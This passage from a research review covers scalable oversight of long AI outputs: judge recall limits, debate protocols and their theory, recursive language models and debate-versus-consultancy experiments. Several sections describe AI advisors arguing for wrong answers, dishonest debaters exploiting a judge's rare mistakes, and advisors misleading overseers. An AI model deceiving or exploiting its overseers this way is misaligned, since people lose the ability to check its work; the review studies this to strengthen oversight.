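Errors fell most for the details that the character entries preserve. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 100,000 words, mix-ups over names fell by three quarters and mismatched descriptions of people's appearance fell by half. Errors in quantities fell by only a fifth, and at 50,000 words they were slightly more common with the record than with the summary. This may be because the record had no heading for quantities.

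These were notes for a writer, and a reviewer's notes may work less well. The writer could also search and reread earlier chapters, which mattered at least as much as the record. At 20,000 words, the full system made 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 9.4 without the record and 9.8 without the search and rereading tools.

### Searching a small window against the whole history

Models that can take in a whole novel would seem to make both extra splits and notes unnecessary. Wan and Chen found that they don't, at least when the judge's task is to list every flaw. They used ConStory-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI judge reports contradictions in a story and quotes the conflicting passages. Its makers designed it for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. When Wan and Chen gave a judge complete stories from an earlier version of their system, it reported fewer and fewer errors for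 each 10,000 words:

| Length of story | Kinds of error per 10,000 words | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Contradictions per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 1.47 | 1.78 | 3.7 |
| 50,000 words | 0.87 | 1.32 | 6.8 |
| 100,000 words | 0.50 | 0.91 | 9.3 |

Wan and Chen summarise this as a drop of roughly 40% from 20,000 to 50,000 words and again from 50,000 to 100,000. That figure is for the density of distinct kinds of error, and it probably exaggerates the judge's weakness. The benchmark has only 19 kinds and counts each only once, so this density would tend to fall with length even if the judge caught everything. The density of individual contradictions is a better guide, and it fell by 26% and then by 31%.

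Longer stories might also contain fewer contradictions per page. Wan and Chen think instead that the judge cannot list every contradiction in such a long text, and their results after the repair support this. With the repair, the summary-based writer's error density rose slightly with length, while their own finished system's stayed within a narrow range.

Wan and Chen's repair lets the judge read the whole story but narrows its search for contradictions. They insert a marker before the last few chapters, so that about 10,000 words follow it whatever the story's length, and the judge reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after the marker. The exception is abandoned plot threads, which the judge looks for across the whole story because a clue the author forgets has no later passage to point to.

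This still requires the judge to remember a detail from up to 90,000 words earlier. To test that, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of contradictory statements, up to 101,000 words apart, in stories of four lengths. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported 119 of the contradictions under the right category and the other under a wrong one. In an earlier trial with a weaker judge, detection fell from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000.

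The planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so the test doesn't measure how well the judge catches subtle contradictions. The judge also raised false alarms: Wan and Chen planted 24 pairs of consistent statements, and it reported a quarter of them as the contradiction it was looking for.

Searching only the end of a story is enough to compare two writing systems. To judge a whole artifact, an overseer could extend the idea by giving each chunk its own reader, who searches that chunk for conflicts with anything before it. In the construction plan, the reader responsible for sections 49 to 56 would also have sections 1 to 48, and could notice that the booking in section 52 conflicts with the one in section 7. Every conflict has a latest section, so exactly one reader is responsible for finding it, even when it takes three or four sections to show. The number of readings stays at eight.

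### The cost of catching the crane clash

At the earlier pace of ten minutes a pair, or five minutes a section, one pass through the plan takes 5 hours 20 minutes.

| Scheme | Total reading | Longest single reading | Does the clash reach one person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, verdicts only | 5 h 20 min | 40 min | No |
| Nine designed splits | 48 h | 40 min | Yes, in exactly one reading |
| 26 random splits | 138 h 40 min | 40 min | With 95% probability |
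| One split with notes | 5 h 20 min, plus the notes | 40 min | If the instructions ask for equipment bookings and dates |
| Eight windows with full history | 24 h | 5 h 20 min | Yes, the reader of sections 49 to 56 |

Notes add by far the least work of the repairs, but only for an overseer who has guessed what kind of flaw to look for. The nine designed splits require neither a guess nor a long memory, but covering flaws that involve three sections would raise the total from 48 hours to at least 528. Windows can handle flaws of any size, but the last reader has to read the entire plan, which the human judge has no time to do. In practice, that reader will be an AI model, and the human judge will check the passages it quotes.

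For AI readers, prices change the ranking. Wan and Chen paid $0.22 per million tokens for new text and $0.007 for text the provider had already processed at the start of an earlier request. Eight windows add up to 36 chunks of reading, of which 28 repeat earlier text. If every request opens with the same text and the instructions come at the end, the input costs only about 11% more than reading the plan once. The nine splits shuffle the sections into different groups, so they get almost no discount and cost about nine times as much as a single reading.

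## How an opponent's choice of passages decides a dispute

A human judge who leaves the reading to AI models still needs to be shown the passages that matter. In a debate, both debaters have read the whole construction plan and the judge has read none of it. Each debater tries to win by showing the judge the passages that help its side.

### Three sections out of 64

The defender claims that the plan is sound. The opponent replies that the builder's only crane has to be at both sites on 13 May, and cites sections 7 and 52. Identifying one of 64 sections takes six bits, so citing both takes 12. The judge spends ten minutes reading the two sections and sees the conflict.

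The judge does not rule yet, because the defender may have an answer. The defender replies that the planners hire a second crane in section 31. Naming that section takes six more bits, and reading it takes the judge five more minutes. The planners do hire a second crane for site B there, but only from 20 May. The defender has no other reply, so the judge rejects the plan after reading three of its 64 sections. This takes 15 minutes, while reading the whole plan would take 5 hours 20 minutes.

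If the hire had started on 12 May, the judge would have changed sides, and the opponent would have lost unless another section cancelled the hire. The judge's opinion can change at every move, so it matters when the debate ends. Irving and colleagues end it when one debater gives up rather than when the judge feels sure, because a judge who has just read sections 7 and 52 will feel sure whether or not the planners hired a second crane in time.

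They also treat a debater who switches to a new argument as having lost. Otherwise, an opponent whose crane argument failed could fall back on a missing permit, and then on a road closure, and the judge might end up reading most of the plan. The full case for or against the plan has thousands of branches, and the judge sees only one. That branch is good evidence only if both debaters were able to pick their best arguments and had an incentive to do so.

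The judge may not need to open all three sections. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photo shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal only one pixel to the judge per game. A player who lies about a pixel's colour risks the other player revealing it, so a player who leaves a claim unchallenged in effect accepts it. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult in informal play. In the crane debate, the opponent could describe the two bookings in words, and a defender who knew the description was accurate would gain nothing by making the judge check it.

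### Four pixels

The same 2018 paper contains an early experiment on chosen evidence. It used images instead of language because dialogue models were too weak. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two programs had access to the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, received only a few inked pixels. Irving and colleagues had trained the judge in advance to name the digit from randomly picked pixels.

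In the debate, one program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing one inked pixel each, up to a total of four or six. They could not fake a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. Neither program was trained. Before each move, they searched through 10,000 simulated continuations of the game and used the judge to see who would win.

Irving and colleagues ran the game under two rules. Under the first, the liar did not have to name a digit, and won if the judge, choosing among all ten, picked any wrong one. Under the second, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge chose only between the two claimed digits. To offset this restriction on the liar, the researchers played all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any of them worked.

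| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge was more accurate with four debated pixels than with six random ones, even though a liar chose half of the four. The middle column gives the fairest measure of what selection adds, because the judge answers the same ten-way question there as in the random-pixel column. Selection adds 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. Making the liar commit to a digit adds another 25.5 and 14.5 points, so with four pixels most of the gain came from the commitment. If the true digit is a 5 and the liar has committed to an 8, the honest player can look for the pixel that best separates the two, without having to rule out the eight other digits.

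Moving last was also an advantage. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. With commitment, the gap fell from 17 percentage points to three.

The experiment had no run in which an honest program chose all the pixels alone, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from choosing pixels well and how much came from having an opponent. The liar succeeded mainly on a few digits, and could particularly easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the players could reveal only ink. If the rules had allowed it, an honest player could have shown that a digit was not an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke. A debater who can only quote would have the same problem with a plan that omits a safety inspection, because no section shows that the inspection is missing.

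### One step out of 19,999

Irving and colleagues chose in advance how many pixels the judge would see. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how few bits a judge needs to read. In their model, two debaters see a string of n bits and argue opposite answers to a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the plan it encodes contains a clash. They take turns writing a transcript of any length. The judge then reads single bits from the string or the transcript and can choose each one based on the bits already read. The debate query complexity of the question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read for the honest debater to be able to win whatever the other one does.

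Their main tool is cross-examination, a procedure in which one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to one step as false. It works on the two lists of 10,000 possible bookings from the set disjointness problem. A circuit, which is a network of simple logical steps called gates, can check the two lists for a clash. It needs 10,000 gates that each ask whether both halves contain a certain booking, and 9,999 more that combine the results two at a time into a single answer. That makes 19,999 gates, and the debate goes as follows:

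1. The defender, who claims that there is no clash, writes down the output of every gate.
2. The opponent names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. This takes 15 bits, since 15 bits can distinguish 32,768 gates.
3. The judge reads those 15 bits, then three more: the output that the defender wrote for that gate and the gate's two inputs. If the output is wrong, the opponent wins.

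Suppose the opponent names the gate for the crane on 13 May. The judge reads 18 bits, sees a yes in both halves of the plan and a "no clash" from the defender, and rejects the plan.

A cleverer defender could fill in that gate correctly and cheat later. But the final output has to be "no clash", so at least one gate must be wrong. The first wrong gate in the order of calculation has correct inputs, so its output cannot follow from them, and the opponent names that gate. If the plan has no clash and the defender is honest, every output follows from its inputs and the opponent has nothing to name.

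The same argument works for any circuit and gives a bound of log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits. It avoids the problem with notes, which was that proving two lists of this size have nothing in common takes about 10,000 bits. The defender's proof is longer than that, at 19,999 bits, but the judge reads almost none of it. The opponent reads all of it, and its failure to find a false step persuades the judge that there isn't one.

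Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a second method that is closer to the argument about Bali and Alaska. The debaters start at the circuit's final gate and walk back towards the input. At each gate, one of them picks the input that supports its side, until they reach a single bit of the original string for the judge to check. The judge reads the whole walk, whose length is the depth of the circuit plus one. That is fine for a shallow circuit such as the one for bookings. If a million steps each depended on the one before, the judge would read about a million moves, while cross-examination would take 23 bits.

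### Fixed lists and pointers

A judge who follows pointers can take account of far more positions than one who reads a fixed list of the same length. If the judge decides in advance which l positions to read, two plans that agree in those positions get the same verdict even if they differ everywhere else, so the verdict can depend on at most l positions. If a change in any position could make the plan faulty, such a judge has to read the entire plan.

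A judge who follows pointers still starts at one fixed position. The bit there can be 0 or 1, and each value can lead to a different second position. Those two can lead to four third positions, and so on. Over l steps, the positions that the judge might visit add up to

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(l−1) = 2^l − 1

The judge still reads l bits to reach a verdict, but what it has found so far determines which bits it reads next. With 20 bits, a fixed list always uses the same 20 positions, while a judge following pointers reads 20 bits from up to 1,048,575 possible positions.

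In the crane debate, a 12-bit pointer to two sections lets the judge catch a clash in any of the plan's 2,016 pairs, rather than only in a pair chosen beforehand.

The formula also gives a lower limit on the number of steps. The answer to the booking question can depend on any of 20,000 bits, and 14 steps can reach at most 16,383, so any debate about it needs at least 15. Cross-examination takes 18 steps, which is close to that limit.

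The 2^l figure is an upper bound on what pointers can do, with or without debaters. Nothing in section 7 points to section 52, and a judge working alone must in the worst case read all 20,000 entries of the two booking lists, even when choosing each entry based on those already read. The opponent, who has read everything, supplies the missing pointer, though the counting argument would also hold if a neutral assistant supplied it.

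The count also excludes the opponent's work. The opponent has to read the whole plan alone, which is how it sees both bookings when no reader of a single chunk does.

### Twenty queries for a million bits

A million bits is about 20,000 words of plain text. The base-2 logarithm of a million is just under 20, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of that size, however complex the problem. That estimate is slightly low, because 20 is the minimum for any question that depends on all million bits. The maximum that cross-examination can require depends on the size of the circuit, and is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

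Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that the problems whose debate query complexity is at most a constant times log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The constant differs from problem to problem. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. PSPACE/poly also allows the computer a hint, whose length is limited in the same way and which may depend on the length of the input but not on its content.

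Irving and colleagues had already shown that debates can settle any problem in PSPACE if the judge may read the whole transcript. Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below a billion. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong figure. After 30 rounds of halving, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

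To reduce the judge's work in such a debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. After the debate, Alice writes out every step by which the judge would reach a verdict from the transcript, and Bob picks one step that he claims is false. The judge checks only that step. If the judge's full calculation takes n³ gates, the judge reads log(n³) + 3 = 3 log n + 3 bits.

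The converse uses the formula for pointers. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads at most a log n bits can visit fewer than n^a positions, so the debaters can skip every round the judge could never read. The remaining debate has modest length, and the hint can be a table, also of modest length, that lists which position the judge reads next.

These results are stated in single bits, and a person can learn little from a single bit of English. To make sense of a booking on 13 May, the judge has to read the section around it. The procedure, in which the opponent names one step and the judge checks it, carries over to human judges, but the number 20 does not. The theorem also leaves out the effort of the debaters, one of whom may have to write millions of lines and the other to check them.

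### A few random sound bites

A judge can also decide a dispute after reading very little, without following pointers. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, imagine a voter who has time to catch only a few moments of an election debate. They prove that if the candidates debate in the right format, the voter can tell with near certainty who won from a few sound bites picked at random.

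In this system, a verifier flips a number of coins proportional to log n and reads a constant number of bits of the debate, regardless of the debate's length. The coins and the question determine which bits it reads before it has seen any of the debate, and this fixed selection is enough to decide every problem in PSPACE. If the true answer is yes and its advocate plays well, the verifier is always right. If the answer is no, the verifier errs at most half the time, and repeating the check can make errors arbitrarily rare.

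This is consistent with the lower bound of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, because the two results count different things. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that even a judge who picks positions at random, and may be wrong a third of the time, needs to read at least log n − 3 bits, or about 17 for a million bits of input. They count every bit the judge reads, whether it comes from the debate or from the artifact under dispute. Condon and colleagues count only the bits read from the debate, and let the verifier read the whole input and compute on it without adding to the count.

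The format spreads every fact over the whole transcript, so that a lie anywhere creates inconsistencies nearly everywhere. In the first of its two stages, each move restates the challenges the player has faced so far and the player's answers. The verifier reads the last two moves and one randomly chosen pair of earlier moves, and checks that they are consistent. A player who changes this record or stalls will contradict the final moves in most rounds. If the underlying game has 100 turns and the debate runs for 2,003 rounds, the cheating player escapes detection with a probability of at most 9.9%.

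The second stage cuts the reading from a few long moves to a few bits. The players write their moves in an error-correcting code, which turns a small difference between two messages into a large one. One part of the code records, for every possible selection of bits from a short string, whether the selected bits contain an odd number of ones. The string 101 becomes 01011010 and the string 100 becomes 00001111. The originals differ in one of three places, and the encoded versions differ in four of eight. The encoded versions of any two different strings differ in exactly half their places, so comparing them at one random place reveals the difference half the time. Because the encoded string doubles in length with every extra bit, Condon and colleagues use this code only on short pieces, which they get from another code based on polynomials.

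After the last round, the player who argues for yes adds a long proof that the verifier would have accepted the decoded debate, or that the other player did not follow the required encoding. This proof is also in a format that the verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits.

In *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Drucker calls a debate stable if, whenever the true answer is no, the player arguing for no can make the transcript differ in a constant fraction of its places from every transcript that would win for yes. The 1995 approach makes a debate at least cubically longer, while Drucker's produces one only slightly longer than the circuit that checks the original debate, so the objection can't be dismissed on grounds of length.

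### Why prose and human judges don't fit the format

A construction plan has none of this redundancy. Changing two characters in section 52, from "13 May" to "20 May", turns a faulty plan into a sound one. A judge who reads two random sections has a 1 in 2,016 chance of reading the conflicting pair.

Asking a debater to encode the plan first doesn't solve the problem. A dishonest defender could encode the corrected version, with 20 May in section 52. The encoding itself would be flawless, and random comparisons with the real text would nearly always match, because only two characters differ. The opponent could point out the discrepancy, but the judge would then be relying on a debater to show where to look again.

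An ordinary computer program that the judge trusts can read the whole plan in a moment and encode it honestly, so the human judge's lack of time doesn't rule out Condon and colleagues' method. The verdict is harder to fit into their format, because the final proof shows that every step of the verifier's calculation is correct, so the calculation must exist as a list of simple logical steps. Nobody has such a list for a person's judgment that four days is long enough for concrete to set, or that "the crane" in section 7 and "the lifting plant" in section 52 are the same machine. Where a precise rule exists, as for bookings in a standard form, a program can usually look for the clash directly.

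*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) makes this point about the whole family of methods. It treats human judgment as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. Once calculations can consult a black box, the main theorems behind checking proofs by random sampling no longer hold. Their proofs replace logical steps with formulas that also accept numbers other than 0 and 1. A formula can take 5 as an input, but nobody can ask a judge what the verdict would be if the answer to a yes-or-no question were 5. Condon and colleagues' method builds on one of these theorems, the PCP theorem, so its guarantee doesn't carry over to human judges.

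*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a related result about calculations that consult a black box that returns random answers. No single advocate, even one who can answer follow-up questions, has a short and reliable way to show that the result of such a calculation is correct.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose debate protocols for calculations that may include human judgments, such as whether a careful reader would accept a clause. One debater writes out the calculation with predictions of the human answers, the other challenges a step, and a person answers the question at that step. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that, under suitable assumptions, a constant number of human answers is enough to check any polynomial-time calculation. In their example, a human rater checking a legal contract would read a small number of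 sentences that doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

Some questions that involve human judgment don't need an opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a method with only one advocate and a judge who checks a random sample of the human answers. It works when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the answers were wrong. The number of checks is roughly proportional to one divided by that share, so if errors in 5% of the answers wouldn't change the verdict, some multiple of 20 checks is enough. The method may suit a question like whether most chapters of a novel are well written.

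The soundness of the construction plan is not robust in this sense. If the calculation relies on a person's answer about each of the 2,016 pairs of sections, a single wrong answer can hide the only clash. The verdict is then reliable only if the error rate is below one in 2,016, and the judge would need thousands of checks, which is no better than going through all the pairs. If an opponent who knows where the clash is points to it, the judge needs only one check.

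### What the proofs take for granted

The opponent in the February 2026 theorems is all-powerful and always finds the false step if there is one, even a single wrong gate in a circuit with a trillion gates. Real debaters have limited ability and can miss a flaw, or know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Chen and colleagues add that debate requires the two models to be equally capable and one of them to be truthful, which may not hold in practice.

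These theorems also assume that the judge never makes a mistake. The verdict in cross-examination depends on one step that the opponent chooses, so even rare mistakes can be serious. Suppose a human judge would misread one step in 1,000. In a list of 19,999 steps, the judge would get about 20 wrong, and an opponent who knows the judge well can win against a sound plan by naming any of them. The liar in the MNIST game exploited the judge in a similar way when it passed off 5s as 8s. A majority vote among several judges, which Irving and colleagues suggest, helps only if the judges don't all misread the same steps.

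The theorems also assume that the debaters know how the judge decides. In training, they would have to learn this from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models that process and finds cases where two opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. It also shows that wrong verdicts do disproportionate harm: for any constant d, there are problems where the debaters make at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least some constant multiple of d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong k times. In debate, the error rate may never fall to about the rate of wrong feedback, although it eventually does in standard online learning.

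Finally, somebody has to divide the claim into steps that a judge can check. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study how much the choice of steps matters when the debaters have limited computing power and the human judge is a black box. In their protocol, one debater, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Her opponent, Bob, then either picks one to dispute or objects that the split is too sensitive, meaning that her conclusion depends too heavily on individual pieces.

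Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If she says two thirds of them do and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick one of her supporting papers at random and have a one-in-four chance of catching a lie. If she says 50 of the 99 support it, the claim could be false with only one paper misreported, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Instead of checking them, he can object to the split, in which case Alice loses.

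A defender who splits "the plan is sound" into 2,016 claims, one for each pair of sections, has chosen about the most sensitive split possible, because one false claim overturns the whole. An opponent who doesn't already know about the crane can do no better than try the pairs one by one. Under this protocol, the defender would lose even if the plan were sound, unless it found a more robust argument. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment purely as a black box can find the false claim with substantially fewer queries than theirs.

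## Whether the choice, the opposition or the reply does the work

Debate combines an adaptive choice of passages, a hostile chooser and a right to reply, and the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits could not separate their effects. Later experiments have changed one of the three at a time, and their results suggest that hostility contributes less than the claim about debate implies.

### Choosing passages without an opponent

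Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a system that finds and combines passages with nobody arguing against it. The model in charge, called the root, does not read the long text directly. The text sits in a programming environment as a stored value, and the root reaches it only by writing code. The loop has four steps:

1. The root learns how long the text is, how it begins and how to open parts of it.
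2. The root writes code. The code can print a passage, search for a word, cut the text into slices, or send any slice to another model with a question about it.
3. The environment runs the code and stores the results. The root sees only the length and the first part of whatever the code printed.
4. The root writes more code in the light of that, and carries on until it stores a final answer.

The third step keeps the root's window from filling up. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, a model with GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens can take 136 turns, and a single turn can contain a loop that sends out thousands of questions. A loop over every pair of sections in the construction plan would send 2,016. The root could also send fewer questions if, like a worker in Ought's scheme, it first found that there is only one crane and then requested only the crane bookings from helpers.

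Zhang and colleagues tested this on OOLONG-Pairs, 20 questions they adapted from OOLONG, a benchmark of counting tasks. Each text holds about 32,000 tokens of short entries. The model must work out each entry's category from its meaning, then give a list that depends on nearly every pair of entries. The F1 score, out of 100, combines the share of the correct list that the answer includes with the share of the answer that is correct.

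| System, all using GPT-5 | Score |
|---|---|
| Reads the text directly | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent, which keeps summarising as its window fills | 0.1 |
| Reads the text directly, but can also run code and call helpers | 28.4 |
| Recursive model without helpers | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of helpers | 58.0 |
| Recursive model, two levels | 65.5 |
| Recursive model, three levels | 76.0 |

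GPT-5's context window could hold the texts eight times, so its size doesn't explain the first score. Newer models may do better unaided than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. Code alone produced more than half of the best score. Helpers added the rest, probably because code can compare labels but can't interpret entries. On a related task, Zhang and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-Coder, used keywords instead when it had no helpers to do the labelling. The three-level system cost an average of 39 cents a question, compared with 16 cents for GPT-5 reading the text directly.

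Bringing distant passages together therefore does not require an adversary. A model whose only task is to answer the question can do it for thousands of pairs.

Choosing what to examine is easier in OOLONG-Pairs than in reviewing a plan. Each question states which relation between entries matters, and nearly all the entries count, so the root doesn't have to guess where to look. A fixed split also works under those conditions, as Roy, Ji and colleagues' labelling system showed. Someone who asks whether a construction plan is sound doesn't say which relations to check, such as those involving cranes.

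The chooser also has to be competent. Qwen3-Coder scored 23.1 on OOLONG-Pairs with one level of helpers and slightly less with two or three. It often made syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of the original experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that deeper recursion could cause redundant calls, a surge in token use and badly formatted answers.

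Training can teach a model to choose well. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained Qwen3-30B on short texts and tested it on longer ones (8,000 and 32,000 tokens for OOLONG-Pairs). When the model worked recursively, its scores on long texts stayed close to its training scores. When it read the texts directly, it often did better in training, but less of the gain carried over to long texts. The researchers also trained it inside Pi, a coding agent that can hand work to helpers. There it learned habits such as sending helpers to read fixed subsets of the data, which worked on short texts but failed on long ones.

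All this training rewarded correct answers, so the researchers needed an answer key, which the overseer of a new novel or codebase doesn't have. A debater's reward depends on the judge's verdict, which the judge can give even when nobody knows the right answer. An opponent may therefore have two advantages over a neutral chooser. It has a reason to look for flaws that nobody asked about, and an overseer can train it without knowing where the flaws are.

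### One advisor or two

The main experiments on opposition compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer. They use QuALITY, a set of questions about stories. The judge sees a question and two answers but not the story. The advisors have the whole story and may quote from it, and software marks the quotations that match the text. In consultancy, the advisor must defend the wrong answer half of the time.

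An advisor with an interest in the outcome picks the passages in both set-ups. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a second advisor with the opposite interest, not the difference between hostile and neutral choice.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, and stories that averaged 6,300 tokens. They also tried GPT-4 in the same roles. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that a second model rated most likely to persuade the judge. The figures are percentages of questions that judges answered correctly.

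| Advisors and judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisors, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 74 | 84 | About 92.5 |
| GPT-4 advisors, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 80 | 78 | About 92.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo advisors, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 or more |
| GPT-4-Turbo advisors, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |

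The figures for human readers of the story are estimates, because neither team had people read it and then judge.

Michael and colleagues' debates were also shorter than their consultancies, at 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. Debaters showed the judge 3.5% of the story in total, or about 970 characters, and consultants showed 5.8%. Judges were more accurate in debates despite seeing less of the story. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim the other side does not dispute carries some weight even without a quotation, while a consultant has to back up everything.

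Judges were also scored on their confidence. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gave each answer 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so in consultancy they would have scored better on average by staying at 50/50, even though they picked the right answer 74% of the time.

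The mistakes show what the second advisor contributed. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 13 of the 25 wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the key passage, which an opponent would have had every reason to quote. Debate had a similar weakness. In 11 of its 24 wrong verdicts, the honest debater failed to use evidence available in the story. These numbers are small, but in both kinds of failure the advisors did not show the judge the right passage.

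GPT-4 gained nothing from debate in that study, probably because it debated badly. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also bad at deceiving human judges, who caught it 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer without an opponent.

Khan and colleagues found that as advisors became more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Accuracy rose in debate because persuasiveness helped models more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one. The benefit of having an opponent therefore grew with the advisors' skill.

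Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, coding and logic, with AI models in every role. Debate again beat consultancy. But on the reading tasks every judge, including the weakest, did best when it had the article. On tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, debate gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone.

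Kenton and colleagues add that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the advisor argues for the wrong answer half of the time. They therefore also tested an advisor that defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the reading tasks it chose correctly 88% of the time, so a judge could match that accuracy by always following it. Judges were more accurate on these tasks with the single advisor than with a debate. But when the advisor had chosen the wrong answer, judges were far more likely to notice if an opponent was there to object.

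This is the closest any of the three studies comes to a neutral assistant that quotes what it thinks is relevant. An opponent lowered accuracy somewhat when the assistant was right, but prevented mistakes when it was wrong. The value of an opponent therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong or dishonest, which the overseer of a strong AI system may not know.

### When the judge cannot see the text

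Most of debate's successes come from experiments that keep the source text from the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call this an artificial barrier. They argue that a judge who hasn't read a text is a poor stand-in for one who couldn't understand it, which is the problem when AI systems are more capable than their overseers. They cite Kenton and colleagues' results, in which debate could do worse than a judge working alone when the judge could see everything.

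Debate may help mostly by getting the right passage to a judge who hasn't read the text. That is a good objection if the question is whether debate lets people supervise an AI that reasons better than they do. With a long artifact, though, the unread text is the actual problem. The judge of a 64-section plan could understand any section but has no time to read them all, so getting the right passage to the judge would help with the hard part of the job.

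The experiments are still far from the oversight of a novel or a codebase. A 6,300-token story takes about 20 minutes to read, so a QuALITY judge could have read it in the time that some debates took. The debaters could easily work with the whole story at once. The question also identified the point in dispute and offered two answers, one of them correct, so nobody had to search the story for an unknown flaw. Length is a real barrier only for human judges, since an AI judge can now take in a whole novel.

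Jiang and colleagues propose replacing opposition with cooperation. Two AI advisors who start with different answers look for the crux, the point their disagreement depends on, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge checks their answer if they agree and makes the decision if they don't. On difficult science and general-knowledge questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

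The result depends on using only questions where the advisors disagreed at first and at least one was right, and on assuming that the advisors would reason honestly. The researchers accept that a dishonest advisor could defeat their method as easily as it could defeat debate. The judge also plays a much smaller role than in debate. Jiang and colleagues show that when the advisors usually reach agreement, accuracy hardly depends on the judge, so two advisors who settle on the same wrong answer will usually get it approved. Together with Kenton and colleagues' result for advisors who choose their own answer, this suggests that opposition slows honest models down but is worth the delay when a model is mistaken or trying to mislead.

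### One critique and no rebuttal

The defender of the construction plan needed a chance to mention the second crane in section 31. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested separately whether a critic helps and whether a right to reply helps in practice.

In Elasky and colleagues' version of debate, one model writes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic of equal strength says whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions over two rounds. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The critic can agree with the solution, which makes it more of an independent checker than an opponent. In consultancy, the first model defends its solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues also ran both procedures without the rebuttals.

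The researchers tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models. Their measure averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Adding a critic raised the score by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pair and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and by 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. Any gains for the other two pairs, gpt-oss and a smaller Qwen pair, could be due to chance.

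Removing the rebuttals had no measurable effect. For the three pairs that benefited, full debates and debates with only the opening statements led to the same verdict in 94 to 99% of cases. One independent critique kept the gain with fewer resources. Adding a second advocate of the solution instead of a critic did not match this gain, at least on the programming problems.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairs to two conditions:

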